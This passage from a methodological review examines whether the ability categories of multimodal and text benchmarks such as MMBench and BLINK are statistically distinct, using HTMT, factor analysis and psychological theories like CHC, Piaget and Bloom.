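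| Benchmark and group | Full and pruned | Full and human | Pruned and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, top 50 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| MMBench, weaker 50 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| BLINK, top 50 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| BLINK, weaker 50 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first column shows that pruning is a reasonable way to save money. It is weak evidence that the method picked the right tasks, because the pruned benchmark is part of the full one and many other selections would probably have done about as well. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Kang and Lee, 2026) sorted 43 benchmarks into 18 categories and looked for the five categories that best reproduced the overall ranking of 30 models. The best five matched it at 0.99. On a larger public leaderboard, even five randomly chosen benchmarks preserved the ranking reasonably well.

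The better agreement with human preference is more interesting, but it isn't an independent check. The program estimated the loadings from a diagram that included the Arena scores, and those loadings were used to choose which tasks to remove. With only 50 models in each group, three of the four improvements are small enough to be due to chance, though the one for BLINK's top 50, from 0.43 to 0.61, probably isn't.

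Pruning tasks did not make the categories distinct. In MMBench, HTMT between cross-instance perception and attribute reasoning rose from 1.03 to 1.20. In BLINK, HTMT between the middle and high levels fell from 1.21 to 0.98, still above 0.90, and the other two pairs of levels ended up at 1.08 and 1.12. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that removing tasks did not reduce the overlap, and take this as a reason to replace the categories with ones from a theory.

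Another explanation is that the pruning rule could hardly have worked, because the VIFs measured repetition within categories and did not measure overlap between them. After pruning, MMBench's two logical reasoning tasks both have a VIF of 2.793, and its two relation reasoning tasks both have 2.133. Pairs of tasks get identical VIFs like these when each task is predicted only from the other task in its category.

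Worse, a rule that removes the tasks most similar to their neighbours tends to reduce the correlations within a category, and HTMT divides by those correlations. The reliability figures for the pruned MMBench imply that the two tasks left in each category correlate at about 0.65 for attribute reasoning and about 0.60 for cross-instance perception. An HTMT of 1.20 then implies that tasks from the two categories correlate at about 0.75, slightly less than the 0.78 in the invented example above, where HTMT was only 1.03. HTMT can therefore rise even when the correlation between categories falls slightly.

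The same conflict appears in other benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues summarise each benchmark's VIFs and worst HTMT as scores between 0 and 1, which can be converted back to the original values. For the benchmark they call SEEDBenchV2, the typical VIF is about 12, which is far too high by their standard, but the worst HTMT is about 0.83, which passes. For MVBench, a video benchmark, the typical VIF is 1.9, which is excellent, but the worst HTMT is about 5.3. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so an HTMT this high means that the tasks within some category barely correlate with one another, which makes the ratio uninformative.

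Categories chosen by intuition don't always overlap too much. SEEDBenchV2's are distinguishable, at least by this test.

Instead of deleting a task, a designer can test whether it belongs in a different category. Desai and colleagues do this by comparing a benchmark's average correlation with the others in its group to its average correlation with those in another group. One benchmark they tested is BBQ, which is meant to reveal social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Models' accuracy on BBQ had a higher average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model may pick John because it is biased or because it misreads the text. The same comparison could show whether BLINK's Counting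 or IQ Test would fit better at another level, but pruning removed both.

### Overlap depends on which models are in the sample

All these numbers depend on both the tasks and the models tested. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of models matters. They ranked models on each MMBench task and defined a task's redundancy as the average correlation between its ranking and the rankings on all the other tasks. They did this separately for the 50 models with the highest overall MMBench scores and the 50 with the lowest.

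Nearly all the tasks were much more redundant among the bottom 50 models, where most pairs of tasks correlated above 0.6. The same was true of SEED-Bench and of AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models are poor at everything, so one that is slightly better than another tends to be better on all tasks, while strong models have the basic skills and differ in where they do well. The paper advises auditors to leave out models that do badly on everything, and lists the dependence on the choice of models as a limitation.

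This matters for the audit of MMBench and BLINK, which pooled more than 190 models. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that a model's score on a task has three independent parts: the model's overall level, its particular strength or weakness in the category, and noise. The noise then cancels out of HTMT, which becomes

HTMT = (variance of overall level) / (variance of overall level + variance of category strengths)

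The same categories can pass or fail the HTMT test depending on which models are included, even if the tasks and abilities stay the same. In a pool with both very weak and very strong models, overall level might have a standard deviation of 20 points and category strengths a standard deviation of 5 points. HTMT is then 400 / 425, or 0.94, and the categories fail. Among models of similar quality, both standard deviations might be 5 points. HTMT is then 25 / 50, or 0.50, and the categories pass easily.

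So an HTMT slightly above 0.90 in a mixed pool is weak evidence against a taxonomy, because other models' scores might separate the categories even though these models' scores don't. In this calculation, however, a wider range of models never raises HTMT above 1, so higher values need another explanation. Unequal loadings and sampling error could perhaps raise it to MMBench's original 1.03. They seem less likely to explain BLINK's 1.21, which means that tasks at different levels correlate more strongly than tasks at the same level. This suggests that some tasks are in the wrong group, or that tasks in different groups have something else in common.

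One possible reason two tasks rank models similarly is that their questions take the same form. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by another model, tended to rank models similarly. Sharing a format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as sharing a concept such as reasoning or refusal. In BLINK, several tasks at different levels require comparing two or more images. A model that handles multiple images badly would do poorly on all of these, whatever kind of perception they were meant to test.

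### Why the top 50 do not settle the matter

Lower correlations among the top 50 models could have causes other than the categories being distinct, so they are not enough to conclude that the categories are fine and that auditors should just test them on good models.

The first is noise. MMBench has about 160 questions per task on average, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score about 2.4 points too high or too low by luck. If the best models differ by only a few points on a task, much of their ranking is due to luck, which weakens its correlation with rankings on other tasks. Image Scene may be an example. It had the highest VIF in the audit of more than 190 models, but in the top 50 its ranking had relatively little in common with the rankings on other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used scores instead of ranks, Image Scene looked redundant again. One would expect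 this if most strong models recognise scenes almost equally well and a few do clearly worse.

How the models were chosen also affects the correlations. Zhang and colleagues chose them by their total score on MMBench, which is made up of the task scores. Among models with nearly the same total, one that does better on some tasks must do worse on others, which lowers the correlations between tasks. The top 50 models probably have more similar totals than the bottom 50, so the effect would be stronger among the top 50.

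Finally, a task can look independent for reasons unrelated to ability. Celebrity Recognition was one of the least redundant tasks in the top 50. Zhang and colleagues say this is because it tests knowledge, while most of the others test perception. But if other commercial models refused these questions as often as GPT-4V did, their developers' privacy rules would also make the ranking of models on this task unusual.

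Some evidence suggests that newer, stronger models show the overlap too. Ok and colleagues grouped the models on a public leaderboard by release date and found that, in every group, five underlying patterns accounted for 86–89% of the variation in scores on 14 benchmarks. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. In their text benchmarks, "knowledge" and "reasoning" were not distinguishable, since model rankings often agreed as well across the two categories as within either one.

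They also tested this question by question. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark, and used these to predict answers they had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The improvement was no smaller, at 0.016, when both tested reasoning. The method can detect a difference, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones.

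However, grouping by release date doesn't narrow the range of ability much, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside large ones. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues note that their comparisons don't account for a general factor, a single dominant dimension of ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks. Models are also not independent. As Ok and colleagues point out, models in one family share their architecture and training data, so 190 models provide fewer than 190 separate pieces of evidence.

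### Comparisons that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to compute HTMT within bands of models of similar overall ability. The bands should be equally wide across the range, and the auditor should sort models into them by their scores on another benchmark, to avoid the artefact that comes from selecting on the total score. If HTMT drops well below 0.90 in every band, the categories are distinct and pooling models of different abilities hid this. If it stays near or above 1, the taxonomy is probably at fault, or the tasks share something like a format.

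Narrow bands contain few models, and the differences between those models are small, so this test needs many questions per task and realistic error margins. Desai and colleagues sensibly compute their margins by resampling whole families of models instead of single models.

An auditor with too few models to split into bands can instead remove the overall level statistically. Desai and colleagues suggest finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then subtracting what this sum predicts from each benchmark's scores. An auditor could do the same with the tasks in MMBench, then check whether scores on tasks in the same category still correlate more with one another than with scores on other tasks. If they don't, the category adds no information beyond a single overall score.

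The designers' grouping could also be compared with random ones. One could randomly assign MMBench's 20 tasks to six groups of the same sizes as the real ones, compute the HTMT values, and repeat this a few thousand times. Every grouping would use scores from the same models, so the models' range of ability would affect them all. If the designers' grouping had lower values than nearly all the random ones, its categories would reflect real differences between the tasks, even if some values were above 0.90. If its values were about average, a developer would learn as much from random categories as from "attribute reasoning" and "cross-instance perception".

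## Finding groups from the scores alone

The tests in the previous section all start from a grouping that a designer has already chosen, whereas exploratory factor analysis derives groups from the scores. It puts tasks together if they rank models in much the same way, whatever headings their designers gave them. It is the main alternative to theory as a source of categories. The argument for it is that if a taxonomy is meant to describe how models' abilities divide up, one could find those divisions in the scores.

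### From a table of scores to named factors

The analyst begins with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task, and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose 200 models are scored on two counting tasks and two tasks on reading text in photographs. The two counting tasks correlate at 0.8, and so do the two reading tasks, but each counting task correlates with each reading task at only 0.3.

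The next step is to decide how many factors to keep. A program breaks the correlations into separate patterns and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation between models the pattern accounts for. Each task contributes 1 to the total variation, so the eigenvalues for these four tasks, 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, add up to 4.

Random scores would also produce some eigenvalues above 1, because some columns correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones. With 200 models and four tasks, the largest random eigenvalue is typically about 1.2 and the second just over 1, so the analyst keeps the first two factors in the example.

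The initial loadings are often hard to interpret, so the analyst usually rotates the factors, which means describing the same pattern from a different angle. Varimax, a popular method, finds the angle at which loadings tend to be either large or near zero.

| Task | Factor 1, before rotation | Factor 2, before rotation | Factor 1, after rotation | Factor 2, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting apples | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
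| Counting dots | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Reading signs | 0.74 | -0.50 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Reading menus | 0.74 | -0.50 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

Before rotation, the two factors seem to be a general ability and a contrast between counting and reading. Rotation replaces them with a counting factor and a reading factor. Both versions reproduce the correlations exactly, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. The choice also changes figures that sound like findings. Of the variation that the tasks share, the first factor accounts for 69% before rotation but 50% after it.

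Finally, the analyst names each factor by looking at the tasks with the highest loadings on it. This is easy with four tasks invented for the purpose, but it is often the weakest step with real benchmarks.

### Six factors in early vision-language models

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, applied the method to models that take images. They started with only four models, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, which is far too few rows for a factor analysis. To get more, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on one of 23 tasks at a time. Counting the original, each model then had 24 versions, and testing every version on 29 tasks gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 measurements.

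Each row of their matrix is therefore a training run. Two tests are grouped together if the same extra training helps or harms both, which is slightly different from grouping tests that the same models do well on.

Most captioning and question-answering tests loaded on one dominant factor, which Tiong and colleagues took to be a general ability. They subtracted what this factor predicted and analysed the remaining variation. Parallel analysis and a second test both indicated six more factors:

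- One grouped the three captioning tests.
- Two separated free-text answers from multiple-choice answers.
- Two separated reading text in images from reasoning and the use of outside knowledge.
- One picked out spatial reasoning.

The two format factors show that a factor need not be an ability. Many of the tests came in two versions made from the same questions. In the free-text version, an answer was marked correct only if it exactly matched a listed one, while in the other version the model chose from five options. The two versions were at opposite ends of both factors.

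Answer length also had a strong effect. Tiong and colleagues put results on a scale where 0 means the extra training changed nothing and 1 is the gain from the most helpful training task. After training on tasks with answers of one to three words, models averaged -0.03 on other tests with answers that short, but -0.85 on tests that needed more than 40 words. After training on tasks with long answers, they averaged -0.90 on the short-answer tests and -0.26 on the long-answer ones.

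Format can also hide an ability. Two of the tests used *New Yorker* cartoons. In one, the model chose the funniest caption, and in the other, it explained the joke. No humour factor appeared, which Tiong and colleagues attribute to the tests' different answer lengths and formats. They may be right, but all the models were bad at humour, so there may have been little shared skill to find.

Their best evidence that some factors reflect abilities comes from analysing each format separately. They found three similar factors in seven free-text tests and in the seven multiple-choice versions, for outside knowledge, reading text, and general or spatial questions. Because these factors appear in both formats, they are much less likely to be an effect of format.

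However, the six factors did not carry over to every model. When Tiong and colleagues derived the factors from three models and used them to reconstruct the scores of the fourth, the error was 14 for MiniGPT-4 and 16 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63 for LLaVA and 86 for BLIP-2. BLIP-2 was by far the strongest of the four. Leaving it out of the analysis cut the error for LLaVA to 25, so one unusual model had a large effect on the factors.

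All four models are now old, and the length effect may be partly due to the fine-tuning, because thousands of training steps on one-word answers tend to make a model answer in one word. But answer format still matters for much newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which introduced the NeuroCognition benchmark, tested models on the same text-form matrix puzzles with and without answer options. GPT-5 scored 54% with options and 60.5% without, Grok 4 Fast 69% and 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 56% and 38.5%. GPT-5 ranked last of the three with options and first without them.

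Tiong and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include both answer formats and a range of answer lengths. This is good advice wherever the categories come from, because a factor analysis could otherwise appear to confirm categories that differ only in answer format.

### One large factor in text benchmarks

Several larger studies of text benchmarks have since looked at the kind of general factor that Tiong and colleagues removed. The NeuroCognition paper analyzed scores from the website Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same underlying ability.

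Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a different kind of dataset in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variation, though parallel analysis supported up to three. The models came from 26 organisations, so the result is unlikely to be due mainly to near-copies of a few popular models. But the analysis left out models built to reason at length before answering, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest current models.

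Krumdick and colleagues also showed that such factors are useful. They built a statistical model around a general factor and used it to choose each new AI model's questions based on that model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, the statistical model predicted accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A factor that predicts results on new tasks is unlikely to be just an accident of one set of scores, but it could still reflect many things, including the amount and quality of a model's training.

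*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which questions may load on which factors. It compared six possible structures, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and questions from six text benchmarks. In the table, misfit measures how far a structure is from the observed correlations, so lower is better. Prediction measures how well a structure predicts answers the analysts held back, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

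| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that all depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

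The last structure has the lowest misfit but predicts poorly, which suggests that it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth, called a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to the benchmark. Its advantage over the third is tiny. There is stronger evidence that neither a general factor alone nor six unrelated abilities are enough to explain the scores.

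They also ran a version of the random-grouping test suggested for MMBench in the previous section. When they shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the group labels are right. Anyone who reports that a taxonomy "fits the data" should also report how well a shuffled version fits.

### Is the general factor just model size?

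A general factor in people's test scores is often interpreted as intelligence. For models, a more mundane possible explanation is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In Hardy and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale, and this relationship was very stable. For five of the six benchmark-specific factors, the change was between -0.08 and 0.13. For the sixth, which was specific to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that tests a lot of knowledge, it was 0.52.

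In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by model size. This master's thesis analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text tasks. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This can't be compared with the 75% in the NeuroCognition paper, which is a share of all variation, including what is unique to each task. In the four-task example above, the same unrotated factor accounts for 69% of the shared variation but 55% of the total.

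Kearns then added model size to the analysis as an influence on the factors, and rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and to stretch the scale near the top and bottom. Ignoring the guessing correction, a rise from 88% to 98% counts nearly five times as much on the new scale as a rise from 50% to 60%. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was a proxy for model size.

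But the thesis also reports that when the rescaled scores were used without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. So the rescaling split the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the split.

Other results in the thesis also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a lot in common. The remaining correlation is unsurprising, since models of the same size can differ greatly in the quality and quantity of their training.

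The three new factors can also be interpreted in more than one way. The first has high loadings on tasks such as counting listed objects and recommending films, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns interprets them as three capabilities that emerge as models grow. Scores on the first factor start to rise in fairly small models, and scores on the third start to rise mostly in the largest ones. But the same pattern could appear if the factors only sorted the tasks by difficulty, into easy, medium and hard.

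It may not matter much to a benchmark designer whether the general factor is size, training quality or something closer to intelligence. In each case, the categories have to explain differences between models that remain after accounting for that factor.

The general factor may not be equally large in tasks with images. The ten benchmarks in the NeuroCognition factor analysis did not include MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The paper did test models on matrix puzzles shown as pictures, and their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This is only a hint that vision is different, because the paper tested just ten models, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.6 could produce a result that low.

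A convincing multimodal study would need many finished models instead of fine-tuned copies of four models. It would also need several tasks for each suspected ability, with the same questions asked in more than one answer format.

### What goes in, and what people call it

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for replacing categories with factors. They tested 60 models on 44 text tasks, extracted eight factors and ranked the models on these "skills" instead of on the tasks. They named the factors with help from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

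Some of the factor names are well supported. The factor for long-document comprehension has loadings of about 0.8 or more on eight reading and summarising tasks. The name "Social / Ethical Judgment" has much weaker support. That factor's highest loadings are 0.38, on a task about offensive comments, and 0.33, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A reader who saw only the name on a leaderboard would not know that the factor accounts for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences between models even on the first of these tasks.

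Even the better-supported factor names might describe something other than a skill. The tasks that load most strongly on the factor called "General NLU" (natural language understanding) are mostly classification tasks with a fixed set of answers. Those on the long-document factor mostly call for written answers, which DeepSeek-R1 graded. The two factors may differ partly because of how models had to answer and who graded the answers.

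Eight may also be too many factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and wanted them to explain 85% of the variation together. Unlike parallel analysis, neither rule accounts for chance. In a table of random scores for 60 models and 44 tasks, the largest eigenvalue would usually be above 3, and more than a dozen would be above 1.

The factors were otherwise fairly stable under small changes to the data. When Maimon and colleagues removed any single task, the factors rotated by at most 2.4 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean a completely different direction. When they removed a random 30% of the models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. The factors' names could still be wrong, though, because a factor that reflects answer format could be just as stable.

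Removing one task at a time also doesn't show what happens when a whole type of task is missing. If a benchmark has no questions about depth, no depth factor can appear, however much models differ in judging depth. One depth task is not enough either, because a factor is something that tasks share. For example, the factors that Tiong and colleagues found explained only 40% of the variation in scores on OLIVE, a set of varied, realistic image questions that they generated with ChatGPT and hired annotators to correct. The rest could be an ability that no other test measured, or it could be noise, and a single test can't show which.

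The reverse also happens. A designer who adds ten counting tasks to a benchmark will probably get a counting factor, and it may look more important than a depth factor that rests on two tasks. Exploratory factor analysis therefore depends more on human judgement than it appears to, because someone chose the tasks, usually with a rough idea of which abilities mattered, and those choices limit which factors can emerge. The choice of models also affects the factors. A pool that runs from tiny to huge models will tend to produce a large general factor, for the reason given in the previous section.

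A theory can help with these problems by letting a designer choose which abilities to write questions for before anyone has scores, and define those abilities independently of whichever tasks happened to be available. But a theory that nobody checks against scores is even less constrained than a factor analysis. A designer could sort questions under the headings of almost any respectable theory of the mind, publish a score for each heading, and never discover that the scores don't reflect separate abilities.

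Kearns describes an earlier study in which the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to group text benchmarks under abilities from CHC theory, a model of human abilities. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and ended up with a general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Kearns concludes that importing whole theories of human cognition is misguided and that researchers should build up from model scores instead. That goes too far on this evidence, because the benchmarks weren't written to measure CHC abilities, and the poor fit might be due to the tasks as much as the theory.

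The two approaches can be combined. A designer can write questions from a theory, with several tasks per ability and more than one answer format, and state in advance which tasks should group together. An exploratory analysis of half the models' scores would then show whether those groups appear when the analysis is not given them. On the other half, the designer could compare the theory's grouping with a single general factor and with shuffled groups, as Hardy and colleagues did with benchmark labels. Ideally, all versions of one model would go in the same half, because near-copies in both halves would make the second test too easy.

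## Choosing a theory to define the abilities

A designer who wants to write questions from a theory first has to pick one. Psychology and education offer several. To improve on intuition, a theory has to supply:

1. Definitions clear enough that two people would write similar questions for the same ability.
2. Boundaries that settle where a doubtful question belongs.
3. Relations between the abilities, such as whether one contains another or has to come before it.
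4. Predictions about scores that could turn out to be false.

Kyllonen sets a similar standard in his OECD chapter, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*. He wants a list of abilities that is comprehensive but short, with little overlap and a clear link from each test to its ability. His criteria do not include predictions, which benchmark designers badly need because, without them, nobody could discover that a theory of people does not apply to models.

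Some benchmarks don't need a cognitive theory. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argues for testing specialised systems on their tasks and general systems on their abilities. By that rule, a tool that only reads invoices should be tested on a representative sample of invoices. A theory is more useful for testing a multimodal model that people will use for jobs nobody listed in advance.

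### CHC theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind some examples) and associative memory. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, visual processing, working memory and acquired knowledge. Some versions of the theory have about eight broad abilities and others have 16. The top level is a single general ability.

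The theory comes from factor analyses of people's test scores. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge in the 1960s. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of 460 datasets, collected over almost a century, and sorted the factors he found into the three levels. Kyllonen notes that Carroll combined the results largely by his own judgement of which factors had similar content. Even the best-supported theory of abilities therefore depends partly on how someone interprets the factors.

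The joint name also suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the label in 1999 because overlapping teams were working on two commercial intelligence tests. Horn thought the general factor was only a statistical by-product. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both men, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

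CHC theory defines its narrow abilities well because they come with tests. One widely used kit has 72 tests for 23 factors, and VisFactor, a benchmark for multimodal models, adapts tests from it. The theory also distinguishes between two kinds of question in BLINK's IQ test: picture sequences and questions about what a flat shape folds into. Completing a sequence is induction, a part of fluid reasoning, whereas folding is usually a test of visual processing. A designer could separate the two and check whether scores on the folding questions correlate with scores on other spatial tasks.

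But the boundaries between abilities are not always clear. In *CDT*, Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025) used CHC theory to label instructions for language models. They cut a list of 82 narrow abilities to 16, then found that "induction" was so broad that it fitted many kinds of instruction. They replaced it with pattern recognition, concept abstraction and hypothesis generation. This made the labelling easier, but the three new abilities lack the support of decades of human test scores.

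The theory's three levels lead to a prediction that model scores could contradict. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability, and two broad abilities have loadings of 0.7 and 0.8 on the general one. Two tasks within the same broad ability should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two tasks from different broad abilities should correlate at 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.36. The ratio of the second correlation to the first, the HTMT, is 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56, which equals the product of the two loadings on the general ability (0.7 × 0.8).

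Kyllonen reports that fluid reasoning is identical or nearly identical to the general factor in people, so a "reasoning" category's loading on that factor would be close to 1. The HTMT between reasoning and visual processing would then be about equal to visual processing's loading. If that loading were 0.92, the two categories would fail the usual 0.90 test even though the theory was right. Finding that reasoning overlaps with every other category therefore wouldn't refute CHC theory, but a benchmark designer may still have no use for a separate reasoning score. Critics of human ability tests similarly argue that publishers report too many separate abilities, given how much the general factor explains.

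There is also no agreed figure for how much the general factor explains. *Turtles All the Way Down* puts it at 50–60% of the common variation in some studies of test batteries, about 35% across Carroll's whole survey, and about 25% when the batteries include unusual tasks, such as tests of particular senses. The choice of tasks therefore affects results for people, much as it does for models.

The most serious objection to the evidence for CHC theory is circularity. The developers of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, a leading commercial battery, used the theory to design the tests and then used the test scores to support the theory. McGrew, one of those developers, accepts that this criticism was fair in the early years but thinks it is now moot. He cites an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. This is good evidence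 that the classification works beyond one publisher's product. However, test publishers now generally design their batteries with CHC theory in mind, so the analysis is not quite an independent discovery of the same abilities.

Critics also say that the theory describes which test scores correlate in people but doesn't explain what happens in someone's head during a test. A benchmark built on it, such as M3GIA, could show that a model is weak at visual processing, but the theory would not identify which step went wrong.

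### Piaget's stages and core knowledge

Jean Piaget wanted to know how children's thinking changes, so his theory has a different shape. He proposed four stages:

- In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age two, infants learn through acting and perceiving. They come to understand that a hidden object still exists.
- In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children use words and symbols but are easily misled by appearances. Many say that a row of counters has more in it after someone spreads it out.
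- In the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven, they can reason systematically about things in front of them, and know that spreading the counters out does not change their number.
- In the formal operational stage, from about eleven, they can reason about abstract and hypothetical cases.

Piaget's individual tasks are well defined, and his theory makes a bold prediction about order, since each stage builds on the one before. A model that handled abstract hypotheses but failed the counter task would contradict this prediction. But the stages are poor headings for abilities. A child in the concrete stage thinks differently about number, weight and classes of object, so "concrete operational" covers many abilities at one level of development. GOLD, the benchmark Xiong and colleagues propose, has to turn a theory of development into a list of separate abilities.

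Later research has also undermined the stages as a description of children, whose progress is much less uniform than the scheme suggests. Children usually grasp that the number of counters stays the same well before they grasp the same point about weight or volume, as Piaget knew. Some of his tasks also tested more than he intended. Children do better on the counter task when a "naughty" teddy bear messes up the row, perhaps because an adult who changes the row on purpose and repeats the question seems to expect a new answer.

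Infants also turned out to know more than Piaget thought. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, and then put a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. By Piaget's account, infants that young should not have expected the hidden box to still be there.

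Spelke went on to argue that people are born with a few separate systems of "core knowledge" for objects, agents and their goals, number, and the geometry of places. She later added a possible system for social partners. This list is closer to what a benchmark designer needs. CoreCognition, a benchmark for multimodal models, draws on this research and on Piaget's work.

The best feature of core knowledge theory is that it predicts particular kinds of failure. Infants about a year old crawl to the container with more crackers when choosing between one and two or between two and three. But they choose at random between two and four, apparently because they can track only about three hidden objects at once. With large groups, success depends on the ratio instead, so six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. A benchmark designer could look for the same patterns in a model's counting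 errors. If the errors depended on something else, such as how the image is cut up before the model processes it, a "number sense" heading would be misleading.

The main weakness of the infant evidence is its heavy reliance on looking times. An infant may look longer at a scene because it contains more movement or is less familiar, without having any expectation about hidden objects. And two-year-olds often search in the wrong place for a ball that a solid barrier must have stopped, although much younger infants seem surprised when an object passes through a barrier. Either looking times overstate what infants know, or searching requires abilities beyond that knowledge. The same two explanations are possible when a model can pick the impossible video out of two but can't say where the ball went. Core knowledge theory also doesn't cover reading, charts or most of what people ask models to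 do.

### Bloom's taxonomy

A committee of American university examiners led by Benjamin Bloom published Bloom's taxonomy in 1956 as a common language for classifying what teachers want students to learn. The 2001 revision, edited by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A second dimension classifies the kind of knowledge involved, such as facts or procedures.

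The levels in Bloom's taxonomy are easy to explain and help examiners notice when an exam tests only recall. But they classify teaching aims, and Bloom's committee did not derive them from studies of how mental abilities are divided. Listing "analyse" and "evaluate" as separate levels is therefore no reason to expect that they require separate abilities.

Deciding the level of a question is also difficult. Teachers who sort exam questions into the six levels often disagree, though they tend to agree more when the levels are merged into two or three. The task is hard partly because the level depends on what the student has already seen. "Why did this bridge collapse?" requires analysis from a student who has to work it out, but only memory from one who heard the explanation in class. A teacher can check the lesson plan, but few people outside the company that trained a model know what was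 in its training data, so nobody can safely label a question "analyse" from its wording alone.

Bloom's taxonomy makes one testable claim, that its levels are ordered by complexity. If so, people who can analyse some material should usually be able to remember and understand it too. The evidence for this order is mixed, especially for the highest levels, and the 2001 revision moved "evaluate" below "create" and relaxed the requirement that each level include those beneath it. BloomBench, which applies these levels to multimodal models, therefore needs its own evidence that they reflect ability.

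### Categories merged from older benchmarks

A designer can merge the categories of existing benchmarks instead of choosing a psychological theory. MERA Multi, a Russian benchmark published in November 2025, takes this approach. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* describes its scheme as a synthesis of earlier skill sets, aligned with three broad parts of "human-like cognition": knowledge, perception and reasoning. The benchmark's designers intend others to extend the scheme.

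Merging existing lists of abilities is a sensible way to avoid omissions, and it gives different benchmarks a shared vocabulary. But it doesn't settle doubtful cases, because the lists differ on them, and it gives no reason to expect any particular pattern of scores.

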